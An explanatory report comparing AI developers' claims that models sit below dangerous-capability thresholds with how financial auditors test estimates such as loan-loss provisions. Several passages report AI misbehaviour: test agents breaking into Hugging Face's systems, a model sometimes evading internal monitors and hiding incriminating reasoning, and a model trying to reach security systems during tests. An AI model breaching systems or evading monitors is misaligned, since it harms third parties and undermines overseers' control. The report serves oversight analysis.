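# Auditing AI developers' own forecasts of dangerous capability thresholds

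## What it means to say a model is below a danger threshold

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worry that a model might acquire dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Each of these companies has published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. The company itself decides whether its models have reached them. When it decides that they have not, it makes a below-threshold claim. Outsiders assessing that claim are in much the same position as an auditor checking a bank's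 own estimate of its future loan losses.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By the end of 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

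Nobody can directly check whether a model is below such a threshold, because that would mean giving the model to a novice and seeing whether they could make a weapon. Companies instead run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Many of these are proxy tests, which measure something safer that stands in for the dangerous capability. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the biological tests follow five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to release, and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses beforehand a score on each that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. If doubt remains, the company can add slower work, such as expert probing or laboratory studies. An internal committee then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI describes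 the verdict as a "holistic judgment", so no single score determines it.

A test result also depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation means getting a model to perform near its best, through prompting, tools, extra training or more computing time. A model that fails a hacking task at the first attempt may pass if it can plan in writing, run code and try fifty times. OpenAI tests a version of its model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Even then, it treats one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In a 2024 review posted on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought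 the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

### Where the companies draw their lines

Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's are in version 2 of its framework, which dates from April 2025 and was still in use in September 2026, when the company rated its model GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. METR quotes their wording from version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, and version 3.1 keeps the category.

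| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | High: meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale"; also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
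| Novel biological or chemical weapons | The model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can produce a threat from start to finish without a person | No separate level in METR's extract |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and use of flaws that matter in practice. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal | A threat that the framework covers |
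| Automated AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress | High: equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant. Critical: fully automated research | A threat that the framework covers |
| Models acting against their developers | Heavy reliance, wide access and enough autonomy that sabotage could plausibly raise the odds of a catastrophe | No threshold; OpenAI studies related abilities without tracking them formally | A threat that the framework covers |

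Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI handles outside its own framework. In an April 2026 addition to its announcement of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced another tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet at a critical level.

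Much of this wording leaves room for judgement, so two honest experts could watch the same novice work with the same model and disagree about whether the help was "meaningful". The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures its High biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model could therefore be above one company's threshold and below the other's without either company making a mistake. The companies differ even more on cybersecurity, where Anthropic's policy has no threshold that a model would cross through hacking ability alone.

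### Below today, below next month, above by next year

When a company says its new model is below the threshold for biological weapons, it may mean only that the model lacks the ability today. Or it may mean that the model will stay below the threshold until the next test, even if users find better prompts and connect better tools in the meantime. A company can also predict when some model will reach the threshold, for example by the end of next year or in the next generation.

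A claim that a model is below a danger threshold nearly always contains a forecast, because a company tests the model over days or weeks and then relies on the result for months. The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) may stay the same after release, but scaffolds improve, and customers who can train the model further may bring out abilities that the testers missed. A company that releases a model without extra safeguards because it tested below the threshold is assuming that none of this will push the model past the threshold before it is tested again. OpenAI acknowledges this uncertainty when it calls its own elicitation a lower bound, and says that it accounts for it in its assessments.

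Continued training adds to the problem. Under the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic planned a full assessment after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. A model just short of its next assessment could therefore have almost four times the effective compute of the last one tested. A claim that models will stay below the threshold throughout that interval has to cover a model that does not yet exist. Anthropic's original policy had addressed this with a buffer, under which the tests were supposed to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before the model became dangerous. That would cover a fourfold interval and a further 50% increase.

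Anthropic reported in October 2024 that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to show the buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had used observation and rough prediction instead. The company then dropped the fixed multiple and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let it deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That judgment still relied on a forecast, but outsiders no longer had a number to check the forecast against.

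Anthropic's current policy leaves a similar gap. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do and how it limits the danger, and intends each report to stay applicable for several months. It promises an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. This covers new models fairly well but does less to address better ways of using an old one.

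In narrow cases, a claim about a model's present capabilities involves no forecast. One is a report of a past result, such as "The model scored 40% on this test last Tuesday." Another is a verdict on a model that stays on an isolated machine and is tested again before every use. A public release fits neither case, because people will use the model outside such a machine and without a new test each time.

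Predictions of when a model will cross a threshold need their own evidence, mainly the trend from one model to the next. A company can be right about today's model and still badly misjudge how soon its successor will cross. The frameworks use these predictions. OpenAI calls for additional safeguards during development both for models that have reached a Critical threshold and for those it forecasts will reach one. Anthropic's threshold for accelerating AI research covers both expected and observed doublings of progress.

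A developer may also be unable to tell whether a model is below or above a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security and paused the work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. If OpenAI had required proof of danger before acting, it would have treated Astra as below the threshold for those three and a half weeks. Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

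### Capability, safeguards and risk

A below-threshold claim is about what a model can do, not whether its safeguards work or whether the remaining risk is low. OpenAI reports evidence on capabilities and safeguards separately, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections when the browser opened a web page. OpenAI concluded that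 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. It justified the release by pointing to its safeguards, which it believed "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task, Sol tried to reach those systems 56% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task midway, and it limited access to the most advanced hacking functions.

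None of this evidence shows that Astra is less capable, and an auditor could confirm every capability result without learning whether the safeguards work. The safeguards also have weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to, and that its written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal incriminating information. Overall risk also depends on factors such as who gets access, how many people try to misuse the model, and what other companies' models already allow them to do.

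A model below a danger threshold is not necessarily safe. Earlier in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at that point. OpenAI says, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, whether the agents had those safeguards mattered more to the outcome than how the models were rated.

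### Two ways to be wrong

A company that wrongly says its model is below a danger threshold does not apply safeguards that its own policy calls for. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and estimates that a novel biological threat could kill millions. Withdrawing the model from the company's website does not always undo the mistake, because the company cannot recall weights that a thief has copied.

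Wrongly rating a model above a danger threshold wastes money and time and prevents some useful work. The measures OpenAI took with Astra give an idea of the scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The rating does not account for all of this, because the Hugging Face incident was partly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some of its customers' legitimate defensive work at a time of growing AI-driven attacks. If a model did not need such limits, blocking that work would do harm with no safety benefit.

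A company can think its model is probably below a danger threshold and still have good reason to use safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *L* the expected harm from going without safeguards if it is, and *C* the full cost of the safeguards, including the useful work they block. If the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth having whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. As an invented example, suppose the safeguards cost $2 billion, and going without them adds a 10% chance of a $200 billion disaster if the model is above the threshold. *L* is then $20 billion, so the safeguards are worth having if *p* is above 10%. A company that was 80% sure its model was below the threshold should still act as if it were above, because *p* would be 20%.

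In practice, *L* is very uncertain. Safeguards also stop only part of the harm, so the danger must be more probable before they are worth their cost. Still, when the possible harm is far larger than that cost, a model being "probably below" the threshold is a weak reason to leave them off. The company pays for a false alarm immediately, while most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on people outside the company.

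### What a crossing still triggers

OpenAI still treats thresholds as conditions for going ahead. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, but it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and stay more protective than the rival.

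Anthropic's earlier policies similarly committed it not to train or deploy a model without the safeguards that the model's capabilities required, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 changed this in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The policy now lists both what Anthropic plans to do itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

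How much changes when a model crosses a threshold now depends on the threshold. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous conversations and controls against theft of the model. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. The matching industry recommendation goes further, saying that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to succeed. Meeting it would probably take security at about the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does not promise this in its own plan for that threshold. For models that might sabotage their developers, Anthropic mainly promises to describe the risk and its monitoring in its Risk Reports.

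The threshold for automated AI research carries the most consequences. Anthropic's plans for it include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. Several of these come from a roadmap of public goals that the company does not regard as hard commitments. A model that crosses the threshold also counts as "highly capable" under the policy, which triggers two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, in which case it will delay until its precautions match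 theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it may still pause.

Anthropic's obligation to bring in outside reviewers depends on the same threshold. It must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that it has not, the review most likely to catch the error is no longer required. As a partial remedy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance, has been able since April 2026 to request an external review regardless of what the company has concluded about the threshold.

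## How financial auditors check estimates that nobody can observe

Company accounts contain many figures that nobody can look up. A manufacturer has to estimate what its warranties will cost, an insurer what its policies will pay out, and a bank how much its borrowers will fail to repay. The managers who make these estimates often have a reason to prefer low ones, because a smaller expected loss means a larger profit this year. Auditors have long had to check such figures and have written detailed rules for doing so.

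The main international rules are in International Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised), or ISA 540, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued in October 2018. The Philippine Auditing and Assurance Standards Council adopted it, and its *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019) reproduces the full text. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2018) gives two main reasons for the revision. Inspectors kept finding the same weaknesses in audits of estimates, and new accounting rules were about to require banks to provide for expected loan losses, which called for more forecasting.

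### What makes an estimate risky

ISA 540 defines an accounting estimate as an amount of money whose measurement is subject to estimation uncertainty, which it defines as "susceptibility to an inherent lack of precision in measurement". This uncertainty remains however carefully the company works. Arithmetic mistakes and bias towards the convenient answer do not count as estimation uncertainty, because a company could in principle eliminate them. They are possible errors, which the auditor is responsible for finding.

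Suppose a hypothetical bank has 1,000 million in outstanding loans. It expects borrowers to stop repaying, or default on, 3% of them, and it expects to lose 40% of each defaulted loan after selling the collateral. Its expected loss is 1,000 million × 3% × 40%, or 12 million. The bank sets this aside as a provision, which reduces its reported profit by 12 million.

An auditor separates this estimate into a method, data and assumptions. The method is the multiplication. The data are the loan records, which the auditor can check against signed contracts and bank statements. The assumptions are the 3% and the 40%, which are judgements about the future and the hardest part to check.

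Three features of an estimate make errors more likely. The first is estimation uncertainty, which arises here because the bank's losses depend on next year's economy. The second is complexity. A real bank would replace the simple multiplication with a model that draws on many sets of data, and errors can occur wherever those sets are connected. The third is subjectivity, the room that the evidence leaves for judgement. If careful experts could defend any default rate from 3% to 4%, the bank's managers have to choose one, and they may favour a rate that raises profits, even without intending to.

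An estimate can have one of these features without the others. Estimating the cost of losing a lawsuit may not take complicated calculations, but it can depend on a single judgement about how the court will rule. A company may need elaborate systems to estimate how much of the stock in a large warehouse has become unsellable, even though the estimate involves little judgement. Estimates of expected loan losses tend to have all three features. The riskier an estimate is, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence has to be.

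The auditor checks whether the 12 million figure and the bank's description of its uncertainty are reasonable under the accounting rules the bank has to follow. The auditor does not have to show that the figure is correct, which nobody could do. Both reasonable and careless estimates can turn out to be right or wrong.

The United States has its own standard for audits of listed companies, *AS 2501*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that do these audits. It replaced three older standards and applies to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditing Accounting Estimates in the COVID 19 Environment* (2020). It is much shorter than ISA 540 but offers auditors essentially the same choice of methods. Its definition of an estimate, unlike ISA 540's, expressly includes a decision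 not to record something in the accounts. A below-threshold claim resembles such a decision, because the developer concludes that there is nothing to act on yet.

### From the bank's figure to the auditor's

The auditor starts by learning how the bank reached 12 million. They ask who chose the 3%, what alternatives those people considered, and who approved the result. They also ask whether the people who set the provision have bonuses that depend on profit. The auditor then decides whether the work needs a specialist, as it usually does for a bank's expected loan losses.

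Auditors next compare the bank's earlier estimates with the actual losses, which they call a retrospective review. When this bank had a much smaller loan book, it made provisions of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9 million in three successive years. The losses came to 2.6, 2.4 and 2.5 million, so each provision was about a quarter too small. Losses over the three years totalled 7.5 million, about 1.32 times the 5.7 million provided. If the current provision of 12 million is too small by the same proportion, the true figure is nearer 15.8 million.

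The auditor cannot simply replace one number with the other, because the bank may have improved its method, and its newer loans may be safer or riskier than the old ones. ISA 540 also warns against using hindsight to condemn judgements that were sound when the bank made them. A shortfall is excusable if an unforeseen recession caused it, but not if the bank ignored late-payment records it already held. The review's main purpose is to learn how far to trust the process that produced this year's figure.

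After this groundwork, the auditor has to test the estimate in at least one of three ways: looking at later events, testing the bank's process, or making an independent estimate. ISA 540 lets auditors combine these methods, for example by testing the default rate one way and the loss rate another.

The auditor usually finishes some weeks after the financial year ends, and by then later events may have resolved some of the uncertainty in an estimate. Suppose a bank expected defaults totalling 30 million, and a borrower that owes 10 million goes bankrupt three weeks into the new year. The bankruptcy is strong evidence about whether the December estimate was reasonable if the borrower was already in serious trouble at the end of the year, but much weaker evidence if the borrower was healthy until a fire destroyed its factory in January. Under PCAOB rules, a later event is relevant to the extent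 that it reflects conditions on the date of the estimate. For most of the bank's loans, a few weeks is too short to show whether the borrower will default.

**Testing the bank's process.** The auditor follows the bank's own steps. To check the data, the auditor compares a sample of loan records with the underlying contracts and makes sure that no loans are missing. To check the method, the auditor repeats the calculation and considers whether the method suits these loans. If the bank has changed its method since last year, the auditor asks what new facts justified the change.

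The assumptions need the most scrutiny. The auditor asks why the bank chose 3% and whether that fits its other assumptions. If the bank predicts rising unemployment in its business plan but assumes in its provision that borrowers will do as well as last year, at least one of the two needs explaining. The auditor also tries other values. Raising the default rate to 4% brings the provision to 16 million, and raising the loss rate to 50% brings it to 15 million. Doing both brings it to 20 million, so two seemingly modest changes increase the expected loss by two-thirds. This sensitivity analysis shows the auditor which assumptions need the strongest evidence. If the bank has not considered such alternatives, the auditor asks it to. If the response is inadequate, the auditor makes a separate estimate where practicable.

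The auditor can make an independent estimate by building a different model, running the bank's model with other assumptions, or hiring an expert to do either. The result may be a single figure, which ISA 540 calls a point estimate, or a range. A range may include only amounts that the evidence supports, so the auditor cannot widen it just to make the bank's figure fit.

Suppose records from similar banks support default rates of 3% to 4% and loss rates of 40% to 50%. The auditor's range is then 12 to 20 million, with the bank's figure of 12 million at the bottom. Now suppose recent sales of repossessed property show that this bank loses about 50% on each default. The range narrows to 15 to 20 million, and the bank's figure falls outside it. Under ISA 540, the misstatement is the difference between the bank's figure and the nearest point of the range, which is 3 million here.

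The bank's record helps the auditor choose between these approaches. The AASC guidance treats testing the company's process as a natural choice when similar past estimates have held up, and suggests an independent estimate when they give reason to doubt the process. After three shortfalls in a row, an auditor who only repeated the bank's calculation would be relying on the process that produced them.

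Whichever approach the auditor chooses, they must still consider bias. ISA 540 defines management bias as a lack of neutrality in preparing information, which covers wishful thinking as well as deceit. If the bank intended to mislead, the bias is fraud. An auditor can rarely find bias by looking at one number, because each choice may be defensible by itself, so the pattern across choices is more revealing. This bank picked 3% from a range of 3% to 4%, and 40% from a range of 40% to 50%. ISA 540 gives an almost identical example of a warning sign, in which a company chooses the end of the range that gives the most favourable result each time.

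The bank guessed too low in all three earlier years. If it had been equally likely to guess too high or too low, and its errors in different years had been unrelated, the chance of this would have been one in eight. That suggests bias but is far from proof, especially since one weak economy could explain all three years. Auditors investigate signs of bias further, but do not count them as misstatements by themselves. American rules also require auditors to look for bias across all of a company's estimates together, since several small biases in the same direction can add up to a large error.

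Finally, the auditor weighs all the evidence. Few borrowers may be behind on their payments today, which supports the bank's estimate. The past shortfalls, the recent bankruptcy and the pessimistic business plan count against it. The 2018 revision added a rule against designing tests that are biased toward finding supporting evidence or leaving out contradictory evidence. It also strengthened the requirement to consider both kinds before reaching a conclusion.

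The bank might then raise its provision to 16 million, and the auditor might accept it. If the bank refuses to correct an important error, the auditor can say publicly that the accounts are wrong in that respect. If the evidence is too thin to support any conclusion, the auditor has to consider how that affects the published opinion, and may decline to give a clean one. Sometimes the reasonable range stays wide. ISA 540 accepts that, for a bank or insurer, it may be several times materiality, which is the size of error that would matter to a reader of the accounts. The bank's description of its uncertainty is then especially important, because a reader who saw only "12 million" would not know that 20 million was also plausible.

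### How well these audits work

Regulators inspect a sample of audits every year, and estimates are among the areas where they most often find fault. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects results for the six largest international networks of audit firms. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) reports that regulators examined the work on estimates in 498 audits of listed companies and similar bodies, and found a significant failure to meet auditing standards in 112 of them, or 22%. That was up from 16% a year earlier and was the highest rate among the 17 topics the survey tracks for these audits. FM magazine's *Global audit inspection findings show modest improvement* reports higher rates in the past, with 32% in the 2016 survey and 29% in the one after it.

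Of the 166 separate findings on estimates, 95 were about auditors who had not properly assessed whether the company's assumptions were reasonable, including by considering evidence against them. This assessment calls for more independent judgement than any other part of the work. Another 31 findings were about failing to check the accuracy of data, and 10 were about failing to consider signs of bias.

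In 2020 inspections, PCAOB staff found more problems with estimates than in any other area except revenue, and singled out provisions for loan losses, according to ABA Banking Journal's *PCAOB* (2021). In the latest IFIAR figures for the largest banks and insurers, regulators found fault with auditors' work on loan losses in 3 of 26 audits (12%), down from 7 of 23 (30%) three years earlier. With so few audits, the drop may be partly due to chance.

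Interviews with auditors suggest why the weakness persists. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors for *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* and found that they tended to check the parts of management's estimate one at a time and did less to question the estimate as a whole. An auditor working this way could confirm the bank's loan records, arithmetic and source for the 3% without ever asking whether a bank with its history should expect a loss of only 12 million. The interviews predate the current standards, which try to correct this habit, but the IFIAR findings about untested assumptions suggest that it continues.

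An inspection finding means that the auditor did too little work to support the opinion, but the company's figure may still have been right. IFIAR does not count how many of the flawed audits covered accounts that were wrong. Regulators choose many audits to inspect because they look risky, so the failure rate among all audits may be lower.

The numbers also depend on who is inspecting. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that 39% of all inspected audits lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion on some matter, whether or not it involved an estimate, down from 46% a year earlier. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%, and then to 8% in the 2025 inspections. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that better auditing explains the whole decline. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB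 Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The government had since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Kramer admits that the case for a softer regulator is speculative, because the inspection process is confidential. But outsiders cannot tell from the published rate how much of the decline reflects better audits rather than easier inspections.

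Financial auditing offers a tested list of questions, but trained auditors often fail to ask them properly. Although these auditors have licences, detailed rules and regulators who check their work, inspectors found serious faults in more than a fifth of the audits where they looked at estimates.

### The same procedures for below-threshold claims

The bank's estimate is an amount of money, while a below-threshold claim is a yes-or-no verdict, so different errors matter. An error of 8 million in a provision is serious wherever it occurs. A developer can greatly underestimate a model's ability without affecting the verdict if the model is far below the threshold, but close to the threshold, a slight underestimate can reverse it. The reviewer therefore needs to know whether the developer's evidence puts the model above or below the threshold, and by how much.

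With that adjustment, each step has a counterpart.

| What the auditor does | In the bank example | Counterpart for a below-threshold claim |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the method, assumptions and data | Find out how the bank got from its loan records to 3%, 40% and 12 million | Find out which tests the developer ran, what results would have worried it, and what it assumes about elicitation and later use |
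| Review past estimates | Compare three earlier provisions with the losses that followed | Compare earlier claims and forecasts with later test results and events |
| Look at later events | Ask whether a borrower that failed in January was already in trouble in December | Ask whether abilities that users or outside testers discover after release were already within the model's reach when the developer assessed it |
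| Test the company's process | Check the records, repeat the calculation and challenge the 3% | Check each step from the proxy tests to the conclusion about real danger |
| Vary the assumptions | Move to 4% and 50%, which gives 20 million | Find the break-even value at which "below" becomes "above" |
| Make an independent estimate | Arrive at a range of 15 to 20 million | Work out a separate figure or range for the ability in question, and compare it with the threshold |
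| Look for bias | Notice that both assumptions come from the flattering end of their ranges | Ask whether choices about tests, cut-off scores and wording repeatedly favour "below" |
| Weigh all the evidence | Set the low number of late payments against the past shortfalls | Give results that suggest danger their full weight, and say so if the evidence cannot settle the matter |

### Where the comparison fails

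Unlike a bank, which eventually learns what it lost, a developer that rates its model below a biological-weapons threshold may never find out whether it was right. If no attack happens, the reason may be that the model was too weak, the safeguards worked, or nobody tried. An attack would be evidence that the claim was wrong only if investigators could work out how much the model had contributed.

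The AASC text states that some accounting estimates may have "no directly observable outcome at all", and it allows auditors to compare an old estimate with a newer one instead. A reviewer of AI models can similarly retest an old model with better elicitation. If the model now does much better, the first assessment was too low. If it does not, the developer may have been right, or both rounds of testing may have missed the same ability. Financial auditors have an easier time choosing between such explanations because they can often use market prices for similar assets, whereas dangerous capabilities have no market price.

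AI developers also have few past cases to learn from. If a bank has 10,000 similar loans, each with an independent 3% chance of default, the share that default will usually fall between about 2.7% and 3.3%. Defaults are not independent in a recession, but even then the bank has thousands of outcomes to study. A developer may release only a few major models a year, and each differs from the last in ways that affect the result. Three misses in a row at the bank justify suspicion, but a developer's three misses might involve different dangers, tests and thresholds, so a reviewer has to explain why they belong in the same series.

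Developers can also change those thresholds. An outside body writes the accounting rules, and a bank that changes its own method has to give its auditor a good reason, but developers write and revise their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, for example, replaced a fixed safety margin with informal estimates. There may be good reasons for a change, since early thresholds were partly guesses about an unfamiliar technology. But if a developer predicts that its models will stay below a threshold for a year and rewrites the threshold after six months, a reviewer has to check the prediction against the old wording, and the developer may have stopped running the tests needed to do that.

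Reviewers of AI developers' forecasts also have no agreed standard. When a financial auditor calls a provision reasonable, accounting rules, professional training and years of past decisions give the word a fairly definite meaning. Nobody has settled how much evidence is needed to claim that a model is below a dangerous capability threshold, how large an error is tolerable, or when a reviewer should refuse to endorse the claim. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the same test results because one requires strong evidence of safety and the other requires only an absence of evidence of danger. Proposals for an AI auditing profession try to set a common standard, but for now reviewers mostly have to set their own and state it openly.

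Finally, financial auditors have leverage because a listed company needs an audit opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence can withhold a clean one, so investors can see that something may be wrong. If a bank refused to show its auditor any loan records, for example, this would affect the published opinion. Most outside reviewers of AI developers cannot compel a company to hand over its test records, its unreleased models or the assessments it chose not to publish. A developer can keep all of these private and still publish its claim that a model is below the threshold.

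## Testing the developer's reasoning step by step

Outsiders who cannot see a developer's test records can still examine the argument that it publishes, much as an auditor tests a bank's own process. The argument for a below-threshold claim normally depends on six premises, although developers rarely write them all down:

1. The developer has considered the routes to harm that matter.
2. Its proxy tests track the dangerous capability.
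3. Its elicitation brought the model near its best.
4. The model scored below a line that the developer fixed in advance.
5. That line corresponds to the capability threshold.
6. Nothing will change enough before the next assessment to push the model over the threshold.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identified most of these assumptions and proposed that regulators make developers publish and justify them. Under their proposal, development would stop if a developer could not do so. Reviewers can use the list of assumptions without accepting that remedy.

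The argument works only if all six premises hold. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each premise, and the premises are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 53% (0.9^6). The conclusion can still be true when a premise fails, because a model may be too weak to be dangerous however badly the developer tested it. But the same flawed method could give the wrong answer for a stronger model.

### The dangers that the developer looked for

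Developers begin by listing the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including who would use it and what help they would need. A reviewer can trust this list more if specialists in the relevant weapons or attacks helped write it, and if the developer explains why it left other dangers out. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify such a list for human misuse, though well-funded state attackers make this harder. They are more doubtful about models acting on their own, which might find routes to catastrophe that no person has considered.

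Omitted dangers are hard to detect because nobody tests for them. One easy check is to compare companies. Anthropic, for instance, has no threshold for hacking ability alone, while OpenAI has two. There may be a good explanation for the difference, but a reviewer should ask for it. Past incidents can also reveal omissions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a test at OpenAI, so a developer that had considered only misuse by its customers would have missed that route to harm.

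If a route is missing, the tests for the other routes may still be sound, but the claim covers less than it seems to. The reviewer should restate it more narrowly, for example as "below the threshold for helping novices with known biological weapons" instead of "not dangerous".

### What a low score rules out

A low score is reassuring only if a model would have to pass the test before it could do the dangerous thing or help someone else do it. In 2025, Anthropic made this argument about hacking exercises in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a practice program. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes the company's view that consistent success on these exercises was probably a minimum requirement for meaningful help with cyber operations, because real systems are more complex and resist repeated attempts. That seems plausible for a model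 attacking a system by itself, but less so for one helping a skilled hacker, who may only need help finding the flaw.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what exactly the developer claims, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. In biology, the claim might be that a novice could not make a weapon with the model's help, while the test consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods. To connect them, the developer needs evidence that a model that does badly on such questions would be little help with the practical work. An uplift study could provide some of this evidence by having one group of novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model and another group without it.

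Tests can also make models look more capable than they are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A developer can therefore fairly say that a high score does not prove danger, but it still needs other evidence to claim that a model is below a threshold.

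### How hard the testers tried

The developer also has to show that its testers got nearly as much out of the model as a determined user could. Testing a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does, is a start. The developer can strengthen its case by showing that extra effort had stopped raising the score, or that an outside team got similar results.

Poor elicitation can invalidate the argument even when the conclusion is true. Meta used its own tests to rule out dangerous hacking ability in one of its models. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, but points out that Meta's tests had not shown this.

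The number of attempts allowed also affects whether a model passes. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. If the tries are independent, such a model has a 65% chance of passing under that rule, compared with 10% if it gets a single try. By the time of Stein-Perlman's critique, Anthropic and OpenAI were allowing one attempt on tasks that tested AI research ability. The right number depends on the danger. Someone attacking a computer system can often try many times and see at once which attempt worked, but a novice with ten different sets of laboratory instructions may not know which one to follow.

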